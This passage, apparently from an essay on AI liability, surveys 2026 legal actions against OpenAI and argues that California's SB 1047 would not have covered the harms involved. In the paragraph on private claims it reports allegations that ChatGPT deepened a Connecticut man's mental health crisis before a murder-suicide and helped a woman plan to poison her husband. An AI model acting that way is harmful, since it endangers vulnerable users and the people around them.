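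Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and added a civil suit on 1 June. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that on 28 September he asked a state court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety mechanisms. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that OpenAI had earlier described ChatGPT as "a general-purpose tool". Jeremy Howard offered much the same defence for AI models in 2024, but it is less persuasive when a tool's maker can watch it being used. Engadget also reports that Canadian regulators pressed OpenAI to change how it handles threats, and that the company agreed to new policies for working with Canadian police.

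Eight more state attorneys general sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) finds that many of their claims resemble those the states had brought against Meta, so these suits are less directly relevant to third-party misuse.

Some private claims involve violence within families. Hindustan Times lists one over a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly deepened his mental health crisis. In another, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors charged her but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence.

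None of these harms would have reached SB 1047's threshold. Only the catch-all for comparable harms could have applied, and a court would hardly have found the eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge comparable in severity to the disasters the bill listed. The bill also did not require a provider to report a dangerous user to the police. If Newsom had signed it, the families would still have had to bring the same claims under existing law.
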